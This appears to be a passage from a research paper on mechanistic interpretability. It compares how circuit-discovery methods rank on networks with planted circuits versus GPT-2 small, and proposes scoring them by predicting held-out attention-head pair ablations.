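With exact patching included, the method rankings from the two ordinary models agree with each other no better than the built network's ranking agrees with one of them. Without it, the two ordinary models' rankings agree closely, and the built network's ranking agrees only moderately with both. This is weak evidence of limited transfer, because there are only ten methods and several are versions of the same one. Two unrelated rankings of ten methods would have a correlation of 0.65 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

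The comparison also changes both how the network was made and how the methods are scored. Edge attribution patching with averages did well on the known circuit and poorly on GPT-2 small, possibly just because CMD uses replacement values from other prompts. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by computing CMD on the built network too. If the methods then ranked in the same order as on GPT-2 small, the disagreement would come from the score and not from how the network was made.

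The ablation would also have to stay the same throughout. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a shared set of tools for finding and testing circuits, notes that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. It adds that research groups have each built their own choice of ablation into their code, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

Two other studies cover both built and ordinarily trained models. In Khan and colleagues' test, Gemini led on built networks but not on Llama-3-8B, where the test covered only ten components. Geng and colleagues found misranked circuits in both settings, so at least that problem carries over. The error rates are harder to compare because, as Geng and colleagues caution, a circuit made of attention heads in one task and a circuit made of connections in another do not use interchangeable units.

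Held-out interventions would give a fairer comparison because an evaluator can score them the same way in built and ordinarily trained models. An evaluator can measure the effect of ablating any two attention heads in GPT-2 small, even though the model's true graph is unknown. It has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, few enough to ablate every pair on a sample of prompts. The evaluator could reveal some of the results, ask each method to predict the rest, and run the same test on networks with planted circuits. Because the true graphs of the planted networks are known, they would also show whether the methods that predict best are the ones that recover the true graph.
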